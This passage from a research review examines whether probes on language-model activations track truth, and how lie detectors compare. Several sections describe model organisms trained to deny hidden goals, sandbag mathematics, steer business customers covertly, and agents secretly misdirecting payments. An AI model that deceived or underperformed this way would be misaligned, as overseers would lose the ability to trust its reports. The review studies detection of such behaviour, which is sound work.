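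A more demanding check would compare answers across situations. Two break-ins might be nearly identical, except that the camera reveals the tampering in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which might look suspicious. But Christiano and colleagues point out that a bad reporter could learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply. They consider this objection far from conclusive, and think some consistency check might make honest answers the easiest to compute.

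Another proposal is to improve the labels. Someone could secretly operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label each case with what really happened. A reporter that simulated an ordinary observer would get some of these cases wrong. One that simulated the best possible human reasoning might get them all right and still fail when an AI used physics that no human understands. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes other proposals for recognising a human simulator by its similarity to models that predict human behaviour. One version tests whether the reporter's activations help another model to predict what people will do. This test would have to allow for the fact that knowing the truth also helps to predict what people believe.

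### From easy questions to hard ones

Experiments can partly show whether real probes generalize beyond cases people can check. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name was "Bob". In Bob's version of addition, for example, a sum counts as correct if its first digit is one too high. They fine-tuned a separate model for each combination of eight base models and twelve datasets.

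They then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. They note that the training data could not determine whether a probe should find the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, because the two are the same in Alice's contexts and differ only in Bob's.

The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, which reached an average AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. Probes trained on Bob's own wrong labels scored 0.53 against the truth, and probes trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87 on her hard questions. The method therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. It recovered 89% when the test changed the name but not the difficulty.

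CCS and the PCA method, which use no labels, recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers fitted them to Alice's easy questions. When the researchers fitted them to all the data, including Bob's contexts and the hard questions, CCS recovered 15% and the PCA method 36%. Much of their success thus depended on someone first selecting questions on which the model could be trusted. A supervised probe trained on the same questions benefits from the same selection and would be harmed by any error in it, so its agreement with the methods that use no labels is less useful as evidence than it looks.

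Supervised probes usually followed the truth in the middle layers but sometimes followed the model's output in later ones. CCS and PCA rarely followed the output at any layer, though they were less accurate overall. Mallen and colleagues suggest using the earliest layer at which a probe comes close to its best performance on its training distribution.

These results are good evidence that a probe can detect something other than what the model is about to answer. Mallen and colleagues add that a probe no more accurate than the output would still be useful if their errors were unrelated. But the experiment doesn't test for a human simulator. People know the answers to all these questions, so a probe that tracked what a well-informed person would believe would match Alice's answers and score perfectly.

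### Negated statements

Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth while changing little else, so negated statements are a simple test of what a probe has learned. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained small neural-network probes on the activations of LLaMA 30B, an early model from Meta. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and inventions, and almost none contained a negation. The probes were 81% to 83% accurate, depending on the layer, on scientific facts, a subject left out of training. They were only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

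A probe that ignored "not" completely would classify a negated statement the same way as the original and be right about 18% of the time, so these probes seem to have responded only partly to the negation. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to between 53% and 60%, still close to chance. They concluded that the probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training data but not elsewhere. That feature might be whether the things a statement mentions are commonly associated, as "earth" and "sun" are, since adding "not" doesn't change the association.

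Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lay in the model, not the probes. For each of six topics, they trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes worked on the negations for none of the six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. The kind of probe made little difference with the more capable models. The results suggest that those models represent truth similarly in affirmative and negative statements.

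That is encouraging, but Bao and colleagues set a low standard, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. They also found that probes trained on simple statements worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama-3.1-8B, though less well with "or" on three topics. In a control experiment, they gave that model random weights and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the pattern did not come from the probes alone.

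Probes on the same model can also pass or fail the negation test depending on which layer they read. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". The probes were nearly perfect on statements of this kind from layer 4 onwards. But they ranked negated statements almost perfectly backwards between layers 4 and 10, with an AUROC close to 0, and correctly in the middle layers.

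Poulis and colleagues, following earlier work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues, explain this with two directions: a general one, along which true statements lie on the same side whether or not they contain "not", and one along which negation swaps the sides. At layer 7, the direction that swaps accounts for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one for about 10%. At layer 12 they account for about a third each, and in later layers the general direction accounts for more. Affirmative statements don't show which direction a probe uses, so a probe from layer 7 and a probe from a middle layer could agree on every affirmative statement in a test set and give opposite rankings of the negated ones.

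### Harder tasks and different prompts

In Mallen and colleagues' experiment, a hard question usually had the same form as an easy one but involved, for instance, a less populous city or a larger number. Poulis and colleagues made questions harder by adding steps. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities were in a certain country. A probe trained on a two-city version of the task had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on the five-city version reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about the harder task, but it did not lie along the direction learned from the easier one. Probes trained on arithmetic with two operations also did poorly with three, scoring below 0.65. Easy-to-hard transfer thus appears to be much less reliable when the harder question requires a different computation.

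The wording of the prompt can change the truth direction a probe finds, even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two truth directions were almost perpendicular. A version with matching final punctuation gave similar results, so punctuation does not fully explain the difference. Probes trained with different questions about correctness had similar directions, which suggests that the prompt's effect depends mainly on whether it asks the model to judge the statement.

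Asking the model for a judgement also helped some probes to transfer. A probe trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts when the prompts contained bare statements, but averaged an AUROC of 0.96 when the prompts included a request for a judgement. Poulis and colleagues read only the last position in each prompt and tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

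Varying the prompts affects some methods more than others. For Mistral 7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced their single prompt format with a mixture of at least ten. The share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, and PCA's fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. CCS and a supervised probe might therefore agree under one prompt format and not under another, even though the questions were equally difficult.

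Agreement under a single prompt can be misleading. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that someone is testing it. Directions from two halves of the data had a cosine of 0.9995 when the prompt wording was the same, but an average cosine of 0.37 when the wording differed. Noël did not test truth probes, though researchers often build them in the same way, by subtracting one average activation from another. Refitting a probe on new questions with the same prompt can show that its direction is stable under that prompt, but could easily miss that the direction depends on the prompt.

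Better labels can remove some of these accidental cues. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) studied probes that classify a model's own answers as correct or incorrect. If correct answers tend to be shorter, a probe trained to separate them from incorrect ones could learn to detect length. The researchers instead attached the word "True" or "False" to each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was appropriate. They balanced the data so that the attached word was appropriate for half of the correct answers and half of the incorrect ones, which means length alone doesn't predict the label.

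They trained probes on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two others, using three small models. The balanced probes did better than ordinary ones in five of the six tests. For Gemma-2-2B, the AUROC on one of the new sets was 0.74 instead of 0.65. On the original questions, however, the ordinary probes did better for two of the three models, as we would expect if they had relied on cues specific to those questions. These differences may not be due to balancing alone, because the balanced probes read the activations at the added word and the ordinary ones read them at the end of the answer. Transfer was modest, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.74. Balancing also can't remove a cue that accompanies every correct answer in the training data, as human belief might.

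### When two labels always coincide

Jayabahu studied the extreme case, in which truth and a rival feature match on every training example. The experiment uses a simple game. A prompt tells the model a secret number, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite:

| User | Secret number | Prescribed answer |
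|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On ally trials, the prescribed answer always matches the secret number. A probe trained only on those trials would therefore have the same labels, and turn out the same, whether the experimenter intended it to detect the secret number or the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this complete match perfect aliasing. Adding more ally trials would not remove it. A contrast-pair search restricted to those trials would not remove it either, because the prescribed answer reverses under negation just as truth does.

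On rival trials, the secret number and the prescribed answer are always opposites, so a probe's AUROC for one is 1 minus its AUROC for the other. A probe that scores 0.080 as a truth detector scores 0.920 as a detector of the prescribed answer. The low score does not show that the model has stopped representing the truth.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fifteen different instructions to deceive rivals, without changing the model. Jayabahu trained a probe on ally trials under one reference instruction and applied it unchanged to the other fourteen. Its AUROC for the secret number on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Jayabahu also trained a new probe on ally trials under each of the fourteen instructions, and these probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000.

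The largest difference occurred under an instruction where both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the new probe scored 0.080 and the reference probe 0.986. These scores can be read in terms of pairs of rival trials in which one secret number is 1 and the other is 0. The two probes ordered at most 9.4% of these pairs the same way, at most 8% correctly and at most 1.4% incorrectly. An experimenter with only ally trials would have had no reason to prefer one probe to the other.

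A separate experiment tested whether labels from rival trials would help. Jayabahu trained one set of probes only on ally trials and another on a mixture of ally and rival trials, with the secret number as the label throughout. Here are the results on held-out rival trials at the final layer of several models:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, ally trials only | AUROC, mixed trials |
|---|---|---|---|
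| Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained by reward | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, trained by reward, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows, the probes trained on ally trials ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. Reversing their signs would correct this but make them wrong on the ally trials. Under perfect aliasing, the training labels don't determine whether a probe follows the prescribed answer, and the last two rows show that it need not. Wherever Jayabahu plotted every layer of a model whose final-layer probe ranked rival trials backwards, the ally-trained probe scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. This fits Mallen and colleagues'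 finding that middle layers are safer than late ones.

The mixed probes show that the secret number was still readable from the activations of models that reliably gave the wrong answer. It is less clear how far this supports a general remedy. The mixed probes were trained on 700 examples and the others on about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them on equal amounts of training data, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra examples. All the main results also come from one game with one-word answers.

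A more serious limit is that the prompt states the secret number, so the mixed probe may have read a retained copy of the prompt instead of something the model had worked out. Jayabahu tested this with a version where the model had to find the number by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B, mixed probes stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas a stated number was readable by layer 4, which is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models deceived rivals reliably in this version, so it did not reproduce the main result. Probes trained on the stated number also did not always transfer to the inferred one. In one Gemma model their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, although new probes trained on the inferred number reached 1.000.

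Mixed fitting also requires deceptive examples with known answers, and someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught deceiving may have none. Separating truth from human belief in the same way would require labelled questions that people get wrong, and labellers cannot identify those questions by consulting their own beliefs.

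## When probes and the model's own answers agree or differ

A supervised probe may track human belief or some other feature that matched its labels rather than truth, so an experimenter might compare its outputs with the model's own answers. If the two always agree, the probe adds no information and may only be detecting what the model is about to answer. If they sometimes differ, either could be right, and the experimenter needs other evidence to decide which.

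The overall rate of agreement doesn't help much with this. Suppose someone who has the correct answers tests probes on two models, with 100 yes-or-no questions each, and counts how often the probe and the model's answer are right:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | Model A: 70, model B: 50 | Model A: 15, model B: 5 |
| Probe wrong | Model A: 5, model B: 15 | Model A: 10, model B: 30 |

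The probe and the model's answer agree when both are right or both are wrong. This happens on 80 questions for each model, so without labels the two models look the same. For model A, 70 of those 80 shared verdicts are correct (88%), but for model B only 50 are (63%). When the verdicts differ, the probe is right three-quarters of the time for model A and a quarter of the time for model B.

### Disagreements in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J

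Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, made the first careful study of such disagreements, using two models that are small by current standards. The questions came from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions based on web searches), SciQ (science exam questions, cut down to one right and one wrong option) and CREAK (true and false claims written by crowdworkers). The researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, and trained a linear probe on labelled examples from the same dataset. They also tried a weighted average of the model's probabilities and the probe's. The accuracies were:

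| Dataset | Model | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT-2 XL | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-2 XL | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | GPT-2 XL | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probe was more accurate in all six cases. Other researchers had compared such gaps to deception, in which a speaker asserts something they know is false. Liu and colleagues therefore checked how confident each method was when the two disagreed. They call a case "deception" if the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong, but they stress that this pattern doesn't show an intention to mislead. They call it confabulation if the model is confident in a wrong answer while the probe is unsure, and heterogeneity if each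 method does better on a different group of questions.

On BoolQ and SciQ, the model's answer was right and the probe wrong almost as often as the reverse, and the two rarely gave high probabilities to opposite answers. Only CREAK had many cases of "deception", and it also had many probe errors. But the models' answers on CREAK were barely better than guesses, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt could have changed the pattern substantially. Much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration. Answers to which a probe gave a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time, whereas GPT-J's own probabilities were poorly calibrated on BoolQ and CREAK.

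The comparison also favours the probe because it was trained on many labelled examples and the model was given none. After the researchers trained GPT-2 XL on correct answers, its answers were more accurate than the original model's probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but 1.7 points less accurate on BoolQ.

The gain from averaging suggests that the two methods' errors are partly independent, since averaging could not help if the probe merely repeated the model's answers. For GPT-J on SciQ, the average was right on 90.5% of questions and the probe on 88.6%. An average of two probabilities can favour the right option only if at least one of them does, so the model's answer must have been right and the probe wrong on at least 1.9% of questions. Both can have been wrong on at most 9.5%, because the average would have been wrong on those questions too. If the errors were independent,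 both would have been wrong on 1.8%. The accuracies therefore rule out complete dependence but are compatible with strong dependence. Liu and colleagues also used 500 labelled examples from each dataset to choose the weights, which would be impossible for questions that nobody can answer.

### How much probes add in newer models

Gekhman and colleagues' classifier detected knowledge that did not show up in the model's output probabilities. But later experiments suggest that the output often contains most of the information a probe can find, even when the model's answers are poor.

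In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 models whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, answered "yes" every time, but a probe trained on arguments with other logical structures separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

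Most of this information had reached the model's output. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" was usually wider for valid conclusions, and it separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. But "yes" always had the higher score, so the model always answered "yes". Moving the cut-off, a single number fitted on other arguments, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect, mainly because it moved the scores back towards the cut-off. The probe added little in larger models. Its advantage in AUROC over the model's own scores fell from 0.076 in the smallest model to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one.

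For the 4-billion-parameter model, Villuri and colleagues report enough to fill in the two-by-two table:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 1,088 | 52 |
| Probe wrong | 30 | 30 |

The probe and the model's answer agreed on 93% of the conclusions, and 97.3% of these shared verdicts were right. The probe alone was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%, so agreement was informative. It would have been more informative if their errors had been independent, because 99.6% of the shared verdicts would then have been right. They shared 30 errors, about seven times as many as independence predicts. When they disagreed, the probe was right in 52 of 82 cases, so always believing the probe would have been slightly better than always believing the answer.

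A misplaced cut-off can't explain Gekhman and colleagues' result, because their measure depended only on how the answers were ranked, and moving a cut-off doesn't change the ranking. But Villuri and colleagues raise a different concern, about experiments in which the model writes its own answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. When their models wrote conclusions themselves, ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, which anyone could spot without the activations.

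Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much activations add to what is visible from outside the model. They built a classifier from the prompt, the answer's text, the model's probabilities and its consistency across repeated attempts, then added a probe's score. This raised the AUROC by about 0.004 when the model had to recall identifiers from cybersecurity catalogues, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The probe alone was more accurate on the first task than on the second, yet it added less, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to what it contributes beyond the answer. For one of the two models, the identifier in the answer was enough to detect errors with an AUROC of 0.98, which left little room for the probe to improve the result.

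On ordinary knowledge questions, a probe may only detect which answer the model will choose. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labelled questions to find the direction in a model's hidden states from the average wrong answer to the average right one. They tested it on 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks of general knowledge, the direction was less accurate for every model than the best way of reading the model's output, by 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points. Directions found on different knowledge benchmarks were similar. The researchers conclude that the direction reflects which answer the model is going to choose, so this similarity may not be evidence of a general truth direction.

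The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions. On it, the direction was more accurate than the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. The direction was also nearly perpendicular to those from the other benchmarks. A probe would be most valuable on questions like these, but the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, one of the larger models. A direction computed from the answers without the questions kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the advantage seems to come from how true the answer sounds by itself.

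Activations may also help with errors that persist when the experimenter rewords the question. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) separated wrong answers that some rewording corrects from those that no rewording corrects. For the persistent errors, signals from the activations were more informative than those from the output. They interpret these errors as ones where the model probably lacks the knowledge or cannot reach it. A probe could therefore warn that an answer is unreliable but might not be able to supply the right one.

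### Probes and transcript readers on lies

Probes should add more information when a model gives a false answer to a question it could have answered correctly. The main alternative to a probe is a transcript reader, usually another language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether a reply is a lie. In some experiments the reader is also given the written reasoning of the model being judged.

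*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of lies and honest replies from publicly available models, covering several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used the same data to test how much access a detector needs. It reports that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie. Access to activations from the layer nearest the output was crucial, but access to additional layers was not. More access did not always help when the detector had to recognise kinds of lie that were absent from its training.

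*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared four lie detectors. One was a language model that read the transcript and the tested model's reasoning. Two were probes: the Apollo probe, trained on statements made under honest or deceptive instructions, and a probe that reads the tested model's activations when it answers the question "Did you lie?". The fourth used the probabilities the tested model assigned to "yes" and "no" as answers to 50 unrelated questions. When the researchers prompted 31 models to lie about trivia, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models.

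They then trained 13 model organisms, which are models given a particular flaw for study. One kind treats the user as a woman, for instance by choosing feminine forms when it translates the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The table gives the median results for the detectors that do not read reasoning. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest replies, so 0.5 is chance.

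| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

This looks like a shared failure. Two detectors that are each right 85% of the time must agree on at least 70% of replies, so these detectors would have agreed considerably in tests on prompted lies, but they then did badly on trained lies. The cut-off was again part of the problem, because the Apollo probe still ranked lies above honest replies three times out of four but was hardly better than chance at the chosen cut-off.

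The transcript reader reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, but it could see the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies where that reasoning mentioned the hidden belief. The result therefore does not show that reading transcripts is better than reading activations.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, obtained much better results from probes. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, about half of which contained falsehoods that contradicted something earlier in the same conversation. Their larger probes took input from six layers and many words at once. On seven of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, the best design had a median AUROC of 0.94 against honest answers to control questions, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The two teams' tests differed in several other ways, so the probe may not account for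 all of the improvement.

When the transcript contains the evidence, probes and transcript readers perform similarly. In one test, AI agents carried out office tasks while secretly pursuing another task, such as sending money to the wrong account. The best probe detected the harmful steps with an AUROC of 0.987, and the best transcript reader without access to the agent's reasoning reached 0.977.

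When the same words could be a lie from one model and honest from another, a reader can't tell which from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight model organisms about hidden goals they did and didn't have, and removed the models' reasoning. For five of the eight, a probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.997. They also asked each organism whether it had answered truthfully, and measured the probability it gave to admitting that it hadn't. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe adds nothing here if both methods make the same errors, but similar AUROCs can't show whether they do.

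The probes had a clearer advantage on the politically sensitive questions that Casademunt and colleagues collected. All four kinds of probe had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model tested except the smallest, while the model's own tendency to admit a falsehood had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96 for models in the Qwen3.5 family. These figures exclude the 81% to 92% of answers that a judge from outside the censored models rated neither clearly false nor clearly truthful.

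Information that a probe finds can also get lost when another method turns the activations into words. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer, which can't be determined from the transcript. A linear probe could detect this from the activations of two models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method translates activations into English, but its explanations never mentioned the hint, and people relying on them would have learned little about the hint's effect. A probe may therefore be right even when such an explanation doesn't support its result.

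### What the model believed at the time

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did worst on a model organism trained to underperform on mathematics questions in English. When it denied having this goal, the AUROC was only 0.63. The researchers argue that the model may not believe it has the goal when asked, in which case the denial is not a lie and the probe has missed nothing. In support, they report that the AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour. But the AUROC may have risen because the probe detected a contradiction between the denial and the visible example.

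Cooney and colleagues, who trained this organism, had reason to think it did hold the belief. Their organisms of this type reasoned about deliberately underperforming 94% of the time on mathematics questions unlike those in their training. Both teams could be right if the belief affects the model while it solves problems but not while it answers questions about itself.

Whether a probe flags a model's denial as dishonest may depend on context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another organism to steer business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and to behave normally with users of a free service. It denied having this goal to both groups. At a cut-off that wrongly flagged 2% of honest denials, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. The researchers suggest the character the model adopts for free users may "believe"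 it has no such goal.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this problem affects most tests of lie detectors. Experimenters often establish what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same in another. But a prompt meant to make a model lie may change its belief instead. When the researchers told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to get it to drop the claim, which they take as a sign that the prompt had changed what it believed about its identity. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. If a probe indicated that Gemini under the first prompt believed "I am Qwen", an experimenter who had labelled the statement a lie would count the probe's result as an error, although it might be correct.

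Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a false answer is a lie. Many tests give a model a fictional part, such as a guard hiding a security breach from the president, and count its false statements as lies. Gemini answered the guard prompt with stage directions about its posture and voice, which suggests that it treated the exchange as fiction. Training can also produce false answers that don't contradict anything the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned to do so automatically, or may have learned that the name changes which answer is right.

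The usual ways of checking what a model believes also have weaknesses. Asking the model again is unreliable when it is maintaining a lie. Its written reasoning can reveal a lie, but labels based only on that reasoning will count any unwritten deception as honest. Smith and colleagues see more promise in actions that contradict a model's words, although a model that only converses can take few such actions. The French translations come close, since a model that chooses feminine forms for the user is acting on information it denies having. But Cooney and colleagues' two versions of this kind of organism used the gender from their training in only 60% and 78% of new situations, though this was more often than earlier organisms did.

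Such doubts can greatly change a probe's score. Suppose a probe flags 65 out of 100 false denials. If the model believed that all 100 were false, the probe missed 35 lies. If the model sincerely believed the 35 that the probe did not flag, the probe made no mistakes and the labels were wrong. Cooney and colleagues point out that deciding between these possibilities is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore verify only lies that are detectable in at least one setting. A test set built from verified lies leaves out those that every available method would miss, so agreement among detectors on that set doesn't show how they would perform on the rest.

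## What steering adds

Probes, CCS and transcript readers observe a model without changing it. Steering intervenes on the model, so it can show whether the output depends on what a probe detects. This rules out one way for a probe to mislead, but steering is a weaker independent check than it appears, because many of the features a probe might detect instead of truth would also pass a steering test.

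### What a successful push shows

A probe may read information that has no effect on the model's answers. Suppose one layer records how formal a statement is, but later layers don't use this to determine whether the statement is true. If the true statements in the probe's training set were more formal than the false ones, the probe could learn to detect formality. Pushing the activations along the probe's direction would then leave the answers unchanged, and the experimenter would have reason to distrust the probe.

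If steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answers, the output depends on that direction, as it should if the probe has found knowledge that the model uses. But Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, warn against concluding that the model represents the concept the experimenter had in mind. They describe a successful steering direction as a handle for controlling behaviour. Such a direction may mix several concepts, be one of many that work, or act by a route that the model does not normally use.

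Steering could succeed even if the direction represents something other than truth. If it represents the opinion of a speaker in the text, steering along it could make the model continue as if the speaker accepted the claim. If it separates a careful persona from a careless one, steering could produce more correct answers without changing any representation of which claims are true. A direction that only makes the word "true" more probable would also change the model's verdicts.

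Suppose an experimenter thinks there is a 50% chance that a probe tracks truth, a 30% chance that it tracks a rival feature that affects the answers, and a 20% chance that it tracks something with no effect on them. Suppose also that steering would succeed 90% of the time in the first two cases and 10% of the time in the third. A success then raises the probability of truth to 61% and the probability of the rival to 36%. Both increases come from the third case, so the odds between truth and the rival stay at five to three.

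### Early results

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make LLaMA-7B more truthful. Using TruthfulQA, they trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that carries information from one word to another. The best probe was 83.3% accurate. They selected the heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations towards truth while the model wrote its answers. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

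The score has to include informativeness because a model that always replies "I have no comment" counts as perfectly truthful. Stronger steering produced more such replies.

Li and colleagues also compared several directions on LLaMA-7B, each at the strength that suited it best. The side effect here is the change in the model's predictions on ordinary web text:

| Direction | Truthful and informative | Side effect |
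|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4% | 0.06 |
| Probe | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The mean difference is the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones. Steering along it improved the score most, but the side effect was more than four times that of steering along the probe's direction. The comparison therefore can't show whether the mean difference would still be better if the side effects were equal. When the model had to choose from a list of answers, steering along the mean difference raised its accuracy only from 25.7% to 28.8%.

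Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested whether steering could make a model treat a false statement as true. They showed LLaMA-2 a Spanish word with an English translation, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked for the verdict TRUE or FALSE. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) for false statements, D⁺ the same average for true statements, and D* the average for false statements after the push. They measured the effect as

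(D* − D) / (D⁺ − D)

which is 0 if the push changes nothing and 1 if the model accepts false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. They measured the effect of the opposite push on true statements in the same way. These are some results for the model with 13 billion parameters:

| Text used to find the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations of cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
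| Locations of cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Locations of cities, with negations | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 |

Directions found on cities also worked on translations, which is better evidence than a gain on the dataset that supplied the direction. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, adds that steering both ways along a direction gives more specific evidence about causal use than a probe's accuracy does.

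The last row weakens the case that the directions represent truth. Marks and Tegmark derived its direction from text with no factual content, which ended in either the most likely next word or the hundredth most likely. It still made the model accept many false translations. In the 70-billion-parameter model, it worked better for this than the mean difference from cities (0.68 compared with 0.58), but it was much worse at making the model reject true statements (0.27 compared with 0.89).

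Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction worked because true translations are also likely text. In the larger model, truth and likelihood correlated at 0.95 on these statements. On negated translations the correlation was −0.89, so steering on those would have distinguished the two features better. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from what people commonly believe.

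### When the check is not independent

A steering vector is often the probe's own direction, so steering with it also applies any rival feature the probe learned. The usual alternative is the mean difference between activations on true and false statements, which often comes from the same labelled examples. If every statement labelled "true" is also widely believed, the average of those activations will reflect common belief as well as truth.

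Shared prompts cause a similar problem. In Noël's study of probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested, which also used mean differences, only 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all prompt wordings, and most of the rest was specific to one part of the wording. A direction built to carry no information about testing could still reproduce a substantial fraction of published probe scores. A probe and a steering vector that share a prompt may therefore agree because of its wording.

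A more independent check would compute the steering vector from different statements, with labels from another source and differently worded prompts. The two vectors will then usually differ, so interpreting the result requires knowing how much they can differ and still represent the same thing.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

Even when a probe and a steering vector come from identical data, the best direction for each job may differ. A good probe has to separate the true statements from the false ones, so it should avoid directions along which statements of the same kind vary widely. The mean difference ignores that variation. The Fisher discriminant, a standard method of classification, corrects for it by using

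w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary within each class.

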